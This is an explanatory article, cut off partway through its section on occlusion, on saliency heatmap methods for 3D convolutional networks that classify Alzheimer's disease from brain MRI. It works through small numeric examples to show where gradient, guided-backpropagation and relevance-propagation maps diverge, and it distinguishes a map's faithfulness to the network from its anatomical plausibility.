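# Saliency heatmaps for 3D convolutional networks on brain MRI and how far their anatomical focus can be trusted

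## Brain scans, 3D networks and what a heatmap claims

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort images into classes. Since about 2015, researchers have trained three-dimensional versions on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the brain, often to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy elderly people. The network outputs only a probability for each class. Saliency heatmaps are one attempt to explain that output. A heatmap method scores every point of the scan by its importance to the output, and viewing software shows the scores as colours over the brain.

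Heatmaps from Alzheimer's networks often highlight the temporal lobe, which the disease damages early. Whether this means the network relied on the temporal lobe depends on how researchers prepare the scans, how the network computes its output and what the heatmap measures.

### From the scanner to a standard brain

An MRI scan of the head is a 3D grid of voxels, here usually cubes about 1 mm across, each with one brightness value. Most networks in this field take T1-weighted scans. T1 is the time a tissue needs to recover its magnetisation after a radio pulse. In a scan that emphasises T1 differences, white matter (the brain's long-range wiring) is bright, grey matter (mostly cell bodies) is darker, and the fluid in and around the brain is nearly black. These scans show anatomy well, including the thickness of the cortex and the size of the fluid-filled ventricles.

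Raw scans are hard to compare because heads differ in size and angle, and scanners differ in their brightness scales. Researchers therefore align each scan to a template, a standard brain with fixed coordinates. Affine alignment shifts, turns, scales and slants the whole head at once. *Analysis and visualization of the effect of multiple sclerosis* uses it because it keeps the local shape of each person's brain. Non-linear alignment also warps the brain piece by piece, so that a shrunken structure stretches towards its size in the template. Regions then match better from person to person, but the warping removes some of the individual differences a classifier might need.

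Skull stripping removes the skull, scalp and other non-brain tissue. It can fail near diseased tissue, and it can leave cues that a network may exploit. Another step puts brightness on a common scale. It is unclear how much of this preparation is necessary. In *How Much MRI Preprocessing Is Enough?*, Pang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared eight levels of preparation on 20,000 brain volumes. With the two lightest levels, training collapsed before completing one pass through the data, which they attribute mainly to excessive variation in brightness. Preparation beyond the third level, which standardises orientation, voxel spacing and brightness, mostly brought small or statistically uncertain gains. The largest gain was in detecting mild cognitive impairment, a decline that can precede dementia, but its confidence interval included zero.

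Alignment also helps researchers analyse heatmaps. Once every brain is in the same coordinates, they can average heatmaps over many people. They can also use an atlas (a standard division of the brain into named regions) to assign each voxel to a region, then add up the scores within the hippocampus or the frontal lobe. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* that neither step would be possible with unaligned images.

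### What Alzheimer's disease changes in the scan

Atrophy is the loss of brain tissue. As cells and their connections die, a structure shrinks and fluid takes up the space, so a T1-weighted scan shows thinner cortex and wider ventricles. In Alzheimer's disease the loss usually begins in the medial (inner) temporal lobe. The most important structures there are the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, and the entorhinal cortex, which relays information between the hippocampus and the rest of the cortex.

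According to the review *The Role of Magnetic Resonance Spectroscopy (MRS), Diffusion‐Tensor‐Imaging (DTI) and Structural MRI*, atrophy is usually visible first in the entorhinal cortex and hippocampus, then in the wider temporal, parietal and frontal cortex and in the thalamus, and only late in the occipital cortex and cerebellum. The early part of this sequence is still under study. *Rostral associations of MRI atrophy of the amygdala and entorhinal cortex* measured the rate of volume loss in two groups of volunteers and placed the entorhinal cortex and the amygdala, a neighbour of the hippocampus, ahead of the hippocampus.

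Most judgements about heatmaps rely on comparison with this anatomy, which is an imprecise standard. Healthy brains also shrink with age, so atrophy alone does not settle the diagnosis. By the time a patient has dementia, the damage is so widespread that the medical literature offers some support for a heatmap centred on almost any part of the cortex. A classifier may also use only a few of the affected regions, so a region that stays dark on the heatmap may still be badly diseased.

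### A small 3D network, step by step

For example, in *Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Rieke, Eitel and colleagues (2018) trained a network to separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy controls. Their 969 T1-weighted scans, 475 of patients and 494 of controls, came from 344 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a public-private research programme that began in 2003 and supplies the data for most studies of this kind. They aligned each scan non-linearly to a template with 1 mm voxels, which gave a volume of 193 × 229 × 193 voxels, or about 8.5 million brightness values. They also removed the skull and rescaled the values at each voxel position to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the training scans.

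The network begins with a convolutional layer, which applies a filter to the scan. The filter is a small cube of adjustable numbers called weights, here 3 × 3 × 3. The computer lays the filter over a block of 27 voxels, multiplies each voxel's value by the weight on top of it, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new volume called a feature map. It then moves the filter along and repeats this until it has covered the whole scan. Values in the feature map are high wherever the scan resembles the pattern in the filter, which might be a boundary between grey matter and fluid facing a certain way. Training sets the weights, so nobody designs these patterns by hand.

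The first layer of Rieke and colleagues' network has 8 filters, so it produces 8 feature maps. The next three layers produce 16, 32 and 64. From the second layer on, each filter takes all the previous layer's maps as input, which lets it respond to combinations of simpler patterns.

The network also uses two other operations, ReLU and pooling. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero and leaves positive values unchanged (ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*)). Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Pooling shrinks the feature maps by keeping one number, often the largest, from each small block. After several rounds of pooling, a map has far fewer cells, and each cell depends on a much larger part of the brain. Deep layers therefore hold richer information about what is present but record its location more coarsely.

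Finally the network flattens the last maps into one long list of numbers and passes the list through two fully connected layers, with 128 and 64 units. Every unit in such a layer takes a weighted sum of all its inputs, so evidence from distant parts of the brain can combine here. Two output units remain, one for Alzheimer's disease (AD) and one for normal controls (NC). Each holds a raw number, *z*, and a function called softmax turns the pair into probabilities:

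*p*(AD) = exp(*z*(AD)) / [exp(*z*(AD)) + exp(*z*(NC))]

If the raw numbers are 2 for AD and 0 for NC, the probability of AD is 0.88. "Class score" can mean either the raw number or the probability, and the heatmap may differ depending on which one is used. Rieke and colleagues used the probability.

Most of the heatmap methods also need the gradient. For a single voxel, the gradient is the rate at which the class score changes when that voxel's brightness changes slightly and everything else stays the same. If the gradient is 0.02, brightening the voxel by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.002. If it is −0.02, the score falls by the same amount. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradients for all 8.5 million voxels in one pass from the output back to the scan. Training uses the same algorithm, but holds the scans fixed and computes how the error changes with the weights. A gradient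 describes only small changes, so it may be a poor guide to what would happen if the whole hippocampus disappeared.

Many people in the dataset had several scans, taken up to two years apart, so Rieke and colleagues kept all of each person's scans on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the network could have scored well by recognising individual brains. They trained and tested five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the people, and reached an accuracy of 0.77 ± 0.06. Always answering "healthy" would have been right for 51% of the scans. The network had learned something useful but was still wrong about nearly one scan in four, which is worth remembering when its heatmaps look convincing.

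That network was early and small. *Efficient and Explainable 3D CNNs for Alzheimer's MRI Diagnosis* (Ropjak and Cernekova, 2025) reports 91.2% accuracy on its own ADNI test set with a ten-layer residual network, a convolutional design with connections that skip over layers. The larger projects of 2025 and 2026 first train a general model on unlabelled scans and then adapt it to a task. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging* (Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with more than 425,000 volumes and derived maps. Its models have up to 676 million parameters and are built on the transformer, a different type of network. Convolutional networks were still the most common design in a 2025 competition for such general models, and small models were competitive with large ones, according to *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk,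 Cerri and colleagues, 2026).

### Three meanings of "reliable"

A heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, is a volume the same size as the scan in which each voxel has a score for its importance to the network's output. Some methods compute a coarser grid and enlarge it to fit. Each heatmap is specific to one trained network, one scan and one class score. It is meant to show which voxels mattered to that score, and does not directly show where the patient's brain is diseased.

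The claim is hard to check because, as Rieke and colleagues acknowledge, there is no ground truth for their heatmaps, meaning no independent knowledge of which voxels carried the signal. They compared the maps with the medical literature instead and found the focus on the temporal lobe reassuring. That comparison tests one of three kinds of reliability that people often confuse.

A heatmap is faithful if it shows what the network used, and plausible if it agrees with what is known of the disease. Both terms come from natural language processing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. A heatmap is repeatable if it stays similar when researchers train the same network again. The weights start from random values and the scans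 usually arrive in random order, so two training runs can end with equal accuracy but different weights.

An invented case shows how a heatmap's plausibility can differ from its faithfulness. Suppose a hospital scans all its Alzheimer's patients on one machine and all its healthy volunteers on another, and the first machine makes a small patch of the cerebellum slightly too bright. A network trained on these scans learns to rely only on that patch. It classifies new scans from the same two machines almost perfectly.

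Now a researcher applies a heatmap method that responds mostly to sharp edges in the scan, regardless of the network's weights. The hippocampus borders on dark fluid, and in a patient with atrophy that border is especially sharp, so the heatmap highlights it. The heatmap is plausible, because a radiologist finds it convincing. But it is unfaithful, because replacing the patient's hippocampus with a healthy one leaves the network's probability of Alzheimer's disease at 0.95, while dimming the patch in the cerebellum lowers it to 0.10.

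Suppose she then tries another method on the same network and scan, and the new heatmap highlights only the patch in the cerebellum. This heatmap is faithful, since the patch did produce the output, but implausible, since Alzheimer's disease reaches the cerebellum late. The network has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in one dataset without being a sign of the disease. The radiologist may well dismiss the heatmap as noise and miss the network's fault.

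Ranking the two methods by how anatomically plausible their heatmaps look would favour the wrong one. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point with the example of a judge who reads an explanation of a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The worst outcome may be an explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the program. Yet plausibility is still a common test of heatmaps in brain imaging. *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN* (2026) takes heatmaps on the medial temporal lobe and ventricles as an indication that the network focuses on meaningful anatomy, and Ropjak and Cernekova call their pipeline clinically meaningful partly because its heatmaps highlight the hippocampus and temporal lobes. Both networks may use those regions, but the heatmaps are weak evidence that they do, because a heatmap method biased towards those regions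 would produce the same picture.

Researchers often judge heatmaps by plausibility because a radiologist can assess it at a glance, whereas nobody can directly observe what a network used. They have to test faithfulness indirectly, for example by deleting the highlighted voxels and watching the output, and each test brings its own assumptions. The same problem arises in language models, where *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

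Repeatability is easier to measure, if there is enough computing time to train a network several times, but it bears only indirectly on faithfulness. The signs of Alzheimer's disease are spread over many regions, so one training run may produce a network that relies on the hippocampus and another a network that relies on the ventricles. Faithful heatmaps of these two networks should differ. The edge-highlighting method from the invented case would give nearly the same heatmap for every network, and most of those heatmaps would be wrong.

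## Gradient methods: sensitivity analysis, guided backpropagation and their relatives

Backpropagation, the backward pass from the class score to the scan, gives one gradient per voxel. Sensitivity analysis displays these gradients as a heatmap, which often looks noisy. Later methods alter the backward pass, average many maps, or distribute the score itself among the voxels instead of using its gradient.

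### Sensitivity analysis

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the method for photographs, starting from a case where importance is easy to read off. If the class score *S* were a weighted sum of the voxels, *S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*, the size of each weight would show how much its voxel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but very close to any one scan it behaves like one, and the weights of that local approximation are the gradients. The heatmap value of voxel *i* is therefore

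*M*ᵢ = |∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ|

A high value means that a small change in the voxel's brightness, up or down, would move the score a lot.

To test whether such maps find objects, Simonyan and colleagues turned them into bounding boxes and entered a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, who had trained on hand-drawn boxes. So the gradient carries information about location, at least for compact objects such as dogs. The result may not hold for atrophy, which is more diffuse.

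The gradient shows how the score would change with small changes to the input, but doesn't explain the score itself. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), sensitivity analysis of a car detector shows what would make an image more or less of a car, but not what makes it a car. For a scan with a 0.95 probability of Alzheimer's disease, the map marks voxels where a small change would raise or lower that probability, and these may not be the ones that brought it up to 0.95.

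Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments. The final capital is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would return more in the second investment. But someone who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends with $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first. Both rankings are correct, but the gradients measure the effect of a small change, while the dollar amounts measure each investment's contribution to the total. A radiologist who asks why the network diagnosed a particular patient usually wants to know the contributions.

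### What the sign and the softmax hide

Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the effect. For example, a voxel at the edge of the hippocampus might have a gradient of −0.02 for the Alzheimer's score. Darkening it, as happens when fluid replaces tissue, would raise the score, which fits atrophy. Darkening a neighbouring voxel with a gradient of +0.02 would lower the score. The heatmap shows 0.02 for both, giving a regional total of 0.04, although darkening both voxels equally would leave the score unchanged.

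Whether to keep the gradient's sign depends on the images. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) got clearer maps from absolute values on everyday photographs, where a ball may be darker or lighter than its background. On handwritten digits, which are always white on black, a positive gradient had a consistent meaning. T1-weighted scans are arguably closer to the digits, since fluid is dark wherever it appears, but Rieke and colleagues still displayed absolute values.

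With two classes, the predicted probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and their gradients differ only in sign. Sensitivity maps discard that sign, so for any given scan the map for "Alzheimer's disease" is identical to the map for "healthy". The map therefore cannot distinguish evidence for the disease from evidence against it.

Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score, partly because a class can gain probability merely through a fall in the other classes' scores. For the probability, which Rieke and colleagues used, the gradient with two classes is

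∂*p*(AD)/∂*x*ᵢ = *p*(AD) · *p*(NC) · ∂[*z*(AD) − *z*(NC)]/∂*x*ᵢ

The first two factors are the same for every voxel, so they scale each person's map without changing its pattern. They matter when researchers average maps over many people. Their product is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. Other things being equal, a scan with a probability of 0.5 therefore counts about 25 times as much in the average as one classified with near certainty.

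This may explain part of a result in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Böhle, Eitel and colleagues, 2019). They trained a network closely similar to Rieke and colleagues' on the same 969 scans and reached 88% test accuracy. In their averaged guided-backpropagation maps, the highest values came from misclassified scans, mostly of healthy people whom the network had labelled as patients. Böhle and colleagues suggest that the network was unsure in these cases, so small changes could easily alter its output. If the wrong answers were generally less confident, the softmax alone would make their maps brighter.

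### Saturation: an important voxel with no gradient

A gradient can also be zero at a voxel that matters. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give a minimal example, a network with two inputs and one hidden unit:

*h* = ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂), *y* = 1 − *h*

The output rises with *x*₁ + *x*₂ until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. If the inputs are the amounts of atrophy in the left and right hippocampus, a patient with 1 in each has an output of 1. A slight change in either input leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero and the sensitivity map is blank, even though the output would be 0 without any atrophy. Removing the atrophy from only one side also leaves the output at 1.

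This problem is likely in brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, because many regions shrink together and the network may need only a few of them to reach a high score. One remedy, integrated gradients, scales the scan up in small steps from a baseline, often all zeros, and averages the gradient along the way. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each side receives 0.5 and the two add up to the output. The method needs many passes through the network, and the user must choose the baseline.

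### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes how the signal passes back through the ReLUs. It combines the plain gradient with deconvolution, an older technique that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) developed in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to show which patterns activate a given unit. All three methods send the signal back through the convolutional layers in the same way, using the same weights. Let *u* be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass, and *s* the signal that reaches it from above in the backward pass.

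| Method | Signal that continues towards the scan |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | *s* if *u* > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvolution | *s* if *s* > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | *s* if *u* > 0 and *s* > 0, otherwise 0 |

Ordinary backpropagation passes no signal back through a ReLU whose input was negative, because the output stays at zero when that input changes slightly. Deconvolution ignores the ReLU's input and instead blocks negative signals on the way back. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which blocks a signal if either the signal or the ReLU's input is negative. They note that neither deconvolution nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient.

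A network with three voxels and three hidden units is enough to show the effect:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)
*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ + *x*₃)
*h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₁)
*S* = 2*h*₁ − 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

For a scan with voxel values 3, 1 and 2, the ReLU inputs are 4, 3 and −1. The hidden units therefore output 4, 3 and 0, and the score is 8 − 6 + 0 = 2.

In the backward pass, the three ReLUs receive the output weights 2, −2 and 1. The plain gradient passes the first two and blocks the third because *h*₃ is inactive. Voxel 1 feeds *h*₁ and receives 2. Voxel 2 feeds both *h*₁ and *h*₂, so it receives 2 − 2 = 0. Voxel 3 feeds *h*₂ and receives −2. Deconvolution passes 2, 0 and 1 through the three ReLUs. Guided backpropagation passes only the 2 at *h*₁, which reaches voxels 1 and 2.

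| Map | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, with sign | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Sensitivity map (absolute value) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Deconvolution | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The sensitivity map and the guided map agree only on voxel 1. Voxel 2 raises the score through one unit and lowers it by the same amount through another, so setting it to zero leaves the score at 2. Guided backpropagation still ranks it joint first. Voxel 3 lowers the score, and setting it to zero raises the score from 2 to 6, but it is dark on the guided map.

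In a deep network this removal happens at every ReLU layer, and it may matter especially for atrophy. Suppose that a hidden unit responds to an intact hippocampus and lowers the Alzheimer's score. In a patient with atrophy, the unit is less active and the score rises. But the signal going back to that unit is negative, so guided backpropagation discards it and passes nothing through the unit to the input. A network that recognises the disease by the loss of healthy tissue could therefore produce a guided map that does not highlight the affected region. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje note that the method can fail to highlight inputs that count against the output, and it does not solve saturation either.

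Springenberg and colleagues wanted sharp pictures of what activates a unit. They judged guided backpropagation by eye, and by that standard it works well. Rieke and colleagues chose it for brain scans because its heatmaps are more focused. They still had to take absolute values at the end, because the backward pass applies the first layer's weights after the last step that blocks negative signals, and those weights can turn a positive value negative.

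Smilkov and colleagues also found that guided maps were the sharpest of those they compared, but tended to fail on photographs with a uniform background and were the weakest at separating two objects in one picture. Both weaknesses matter for brain imaging, where a skull-stripped brain is surrounded by uniform black and the two classes share the same anatomy. Later tests cast more serious doubt on the method, because guided maps changed little when researchers scrambled the network's weights.

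### Input × Gradient and its hidden baseline

In the investment example, the right way to find each investment's contribution was to multiply its gradient by the amount invested. Input × Gradient does this for every voxel:

*R*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ · ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ

In the three-voxel network, multiplying the signed gradients 2, 0 and −2 by the voxel values 3, 1 and 2 gives contributions of 6, 0 and −4, which add up to the score of 2. The contributions always add up to the score in a ReLU network whose units have no bias (a constant added to a unit's weighted sum). With biases, part of the score comes from the biases, so the voxel contributions no longer add up to the whole score.

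The product estimates how much the score would fall if the voxel went to zero, and is calculated as if the gradient stayed constant. For voxel 1 the estimated fall is 6, but the score falls by 4, from 2 to −2, because *h*₃ switches on as voxel 1 decreases. The method does not help with saturation, since a gradient of zero times any brightness is zero.

Input × Gradient therefore uses zero as an implicit baseline. On an unstandardised scan, zero brightness means air or the blank space left by skull stripping, so the heatmap estimates the effect of replacing each voxel with non-brain. Smilkov and colleagues point out that, for photographs, if black is 0, the heatmap never highlights a black ball, even when the classifier recognises it. The enlarged ventricles of an Alzheimer's patient are also nearly black, so Input × Gradient on raw brightness makes them faint in the heatmap.

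Standardising the scans moves the baseline. After the rescaling that Rieke and colleagues applied, zero would represent the average brightness at each position across the training scans. This can reverse the sign of a voxel in the heatmap. Suppose that a voxel's brightness is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, because fluid has replaced tissue there, and that its gradient is −0.01. The product of brightness and gradient is −0.0005, which is weak evidence against Alzheimer's disease. If the average brightness at that position is 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standardised value is −2, the gradient in the new units is −0.002, and the product is +0.004. The voxel now counts as evidence for the disease, and its magnitude is eight times as large. This change comes only from the reference point, because the network computes the same function of the scan in both cases.

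For atrophy, an average brain is probably the more sensible baseline, although an average of patients and controls is already somewhat atrophied. Whichever baseline researchers use, a heatmap of this kind is hard to interpret unless they report how they scaled the scans.

Multiplying the gradient by the scan also makes the scan's own structure visible in the map. The product often looks sharper than the gradient, but Smilkov and colleagues caution that some of the sharpness may come from edges in the image. A clear outline of the cortex is therefore weak evidence that the network relied on the cortex.

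### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations for the speckle in gradient maps. The scattered pixels might really be central to the network's output, or the gradient might fluctuate so sharply that its value at one exact image means little. To examine the second explanation, they gradually added noise to a photograph, always too little for people to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel changed greatly.

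SmoothGrad therefore replaces the gradient at one point with an average over its neighbourhood. It adds random noise to the scan, computes the map, repeats this *n* times with fresh noise and averages:

*M̂*(*x*) = (1/*n*) · [*M*(*x* + *e*₁) + *M*(*x* + *e*₂) + … + *M*(*x* + *e*ₙ)]

Each *e* is a volume of independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. *M* is the signed gradient, so fluctuations in opposite directions cancel, which they would not do if absolute values were averaged. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10–20% of the image's brightness range worked best, and that the map changed little beyond 50 samples. The same averaging works with guided backpropagation and other gradient methods.

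Both settings come from photographs, and the evidence for them is visual. In 200 randomly chosen images, SmoothGrad maps looked more coherent than plain gradients, and the improvement was greatest for objects on a uniform background. Skull-stripped brains also have a uniform background, so their maps may improve in the same way. However, coherence is close to plausibility, and benchmarks with a known answer are a better test of accuracy.

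As *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out, the noise SmoothGrad adds also pushes some values outside the range that real images can have, where the network's behaviour is of no interest. The paper attributes about 12.6% of the noise in nearly every SmoothGrad map to this source. Raw brain scans may be worse affected, because most of a skull-stripped volume is background at the lowest possible brightness, so roughly half of the noisy values there fall below anything the scanner produces.

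### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts from the score itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed it as a way to divide a classifier's output among the pixels. The output unit receives relevance equal to the class score. Each unit then passes its relevance down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. The basic rule, LRP-0, is

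*R*ⱼ = Σₖ [*a*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ] · *R*ₖ

Here *a*ⱼ is the output of a lower unit *j*, *w*ⱼₖ is the weight from *j* to an upper unit *k*, and the denominator sums over every input to *k*. Since the shares add up to 1, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what goes to bias terms. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* compares this to electric current, which splits at each junction without loss.

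In the three-voxel network, *h*₁ contributes 8 to the score of 2 and *h*₂ contributes −6, so those are their relevances. Voxels 1 and 2 supplied 3 and 1 of the 4 that entered *h*₁, so they receive 6 and 2. Voxels 2 and 3 supplied 1 and 2 of the 3 that entered *h*₂, so they receive −2 and −4. The totals for voxels 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 0 and −4.

These values are the same as those from Input × Gradient, and *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) shows why. The relevance of *h*₁ contains its output as a factor (4 × 2 = 8), and the next step divides by that output. The 4 therefore cancels, leaving voxel 1 with its own value times the weights on the path (3 × 1 × 2 = 6). The same cancellation happens at every layer. Both methods pass nothing back through an inactive ReLU, and at a max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each block, both send everything to the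 cell that held that value.

Applying LRP-0 throughout a network gives the same result as Input × Gradient if the network uses ReLUs or similar piecewise linear units, the denominators include the bias terms, and the calculation starts from the raw class score. Ancona and colleagues proved this as a special case of a more general result, and found that it does not hold for other nonlinear units such as the sigmoid. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing LRP-0 through Input × Gradient to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero.

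A heatmap made with LRP-0 therefore has the same implicit baseline as Input × Gradient and fails in the same way under saturation. This basic rule cannot overcome saturation, although Smilkov and colleagues list LRP among the methods designed to do so. In the saturated two-input network, LRP-0 assigns the whole output of 1 to the bias term and nothing to either hippocampus.

Practical versions of LRP modify the basic rule. LRP-ε adds a small number ε of the same sign to the denominator to prevent division by values near zero. A tiny ε hardly changes the result, but a larger one absorbs some relevance where contributions nearly cancel, which can be useful. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) cites experiments that penalised networks during training for relevance in the background of images. The networks resisted background cues better when the penalty used LRP-ε than when it used LRP-0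 or plain gradients.

The αβ-rule separates contributions that raise a unit's input from those that lower it:

*R*ⱼ = Σₖ [α · *c*⁺ⱼₖ / Σⱼ *c*⁺ⱼₖ − β · *c*⁻ⱼₖ / Σⱼ *c*⁻ⱼₖ] · *R*ₖ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

In this formula *c*⁺ⱼₖ is the contribution *a*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and *c*⁻ⱼₖ is the same for negative contributions. With α = 2 and β = 1, the first step in the three-voxel network gives 4 to *h*₁ and −2 to *h*₂, which still adds up to 2. With α = 1 and β = 0, also called the z-plus rule, the negative part disappears. This rule gives both units of relevance to *h*₁, and from there 1.5 to voxel 1 and 0.5 to voxel 2.

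| Map | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 6 | 0 | −4 |
| LRP-0 | 6 | 0 | −4 |
| LRP with the z-plus rule | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Z-plus maps are easier to read because a positive score produces no negative relevance. But in this example the map shares a fault with guided backpropagation. Voxel 3, which strongly lowers the score, is dark, and voxel 2, which has no net effect, receives a quarter of the relevance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also warns that some LRP rules can give relevance to an input that the output does not depend on at all.

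Böhle and colleagues used this family of rules on their Alzheimer's network, with β = 0 for most of the analysis. They chose this value because a deep unit covers a large part of the brain, and if most of that area looks healthy, the negative terms reduce the relevance of a small damaged structure inside it. Higher values of β gave sparser maps with broadly similar patterns.

They also found that LRP assigned much more relevance for Alzheimer's disease in patients than in healthy people, whereas guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both groups. They took this as a sign that LRP is more specific to the disease. But much of the contrast follows from how LRP calculates relevance. If relevance adds up to the Alzheimer's score, LRP distributes nine times as much over a scan with a score of 0.9 as over one with 0.1, so the contrast would appear even if LRP put all the relevance in the wrong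 places.

LRP has many settings, so two studies that both report using it may have computed quite different things. Standardised scans contain negative voxel values, so the first layer may need its own rule, and *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* offers several. It also advises using few fully connected layers, because LRP spreads relevance too widely in them. For the hidden layers, it suggests starting with z-plus and switching to α = 2, β = 1 if the map is too diffuse. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, using different rules in different layers gives more faithful maps than any single rule. *EVO-LRP* (2025) tunes the settings by evolutionary search, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) recommends that researchers justify the rule they choose for each layer.

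### Memory, speckle and display in three dimensions

None of these formulas depends on the number of dimensions, and the code that Rieke and colleagues published uses the same functions for photographs and brain scans. The practical difficulty is the size of their scans, which have about 57 times as many values as a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Stored as 32-bit numbers, one scan takes 34 megabytes, and the eight feature maps of the first layer take about 270. The computer must keep these intermediate values in memory because the backward pass uses them to determine which ReLUs were active and which cell had the largest value at each pooling step.

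Training needs even more memory. Rieke and colleagues used batches of five scans, so the first layer's feature maps alone took up nearly 1.4 gigabytes. A network that fits in memory during training will therefore usually fit when computing a heatmap for one scan at a time. SmoothGrad with 50 samples takes 50 times as long, but it needs no extra memory if the program processes the noisy copies one at a time and keeps a running total.

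Speckle is probably worse in volumes than in photographs because of pooling. During backpropagation, a max-pooling layer passes the signal only to the cell that had the largest value in each block. That is one cell in 4 for a photograph with 2 × 2 blocks, but one in 8 for a volume with 2 × 2 × 2 blocks and one in 27 with 3 × 3 × 3 blocks. Böhle and colleagues' network has two layers of each of these 3D kinds. The convolutions in between spread the signal out again, but unevenly, so neighbouring voxels in the same piece of tissue can get very different scores, sometimes with opposite signs. On a large photograph classifier, Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a pixel's effect.

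Researchers often blur heatmaps to reduce noise, replacing each score with a weighted average of the scores around it. SmoothGrad instead averages each voxel's gradient over noisy versions of the scan, without mixing voxels. The result of blurring depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after it. If two neighbouring voxels have gradients of +0.02 and −0.02, averaging first gives 0, and taking absolute values first gives 0.02. Averaging first therefore removes areas where the effects cancel, while taking absolute values first turns them into smooth bright patches that look like a finding. Blurring also spreads scores across anatomical borders, which is a problem for a structure as thin as the entorhinal cortex.

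Finally, researchers have to choose a colour scale. A few voxels usually have far higher gradients than the rest, and without a cap they would leave everything else black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the scale at the 99th percentile. Böhle and colleagues cap it at the 99.5th and hide everything below the 50th for group averages, or below the 90th for individual patients. Over a whole volume of 8.5 million voxels, a cap at the 99.5th percentile means about 43,000 voxels can all appear in the brightest colour. They occupy 43 cubic centimetres, several times the volume of both hippocampi together.

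Böhle and colleagues took their percentile cut-offs from the average patient's map and applied them to everyone, so a weak map stays dark. If researchers instead set the cut-offs separately for each scan, every map has the same share of bright voxels. A scan that the network barely responds to then looks as vivid as one that it responds to strongly.

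## Occlusion: blanking cubes or whole brain regions

Occlusion blanks part of the scan, runs the network again and records how far the class score falls. It measures the effect of a large change to the scan, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a slight change to a voxel. It works with any classifier because it needs no access to the network's weights or layers. Its scores are also easy to interpret, since a score of 0.3 means that the predicted probability of Alzheimer's disease fell by 0.3 when that part of the scan was blank.

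### Sliding a cube through the scan

Zeiler and Fergus used the method on photographs to test whether a classifier recognises an object itself or relies on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across each picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply. If the dog's ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in a deep layer responded to lettering, but the classification depended most on a wheel. A strongly active feature does not necessarily have the most effect on the output.

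On a brain scan the square becomes a cube:

1. Run the network on the intact scan and note the class probability.
2. Set every voxel inside the cube to a fixed value and run the network again.
3. Subtract the new probability from the original one and store the difference at the cube's centre.
4. Move the cube by a fixed step and repeat until it has covered the whole scan.

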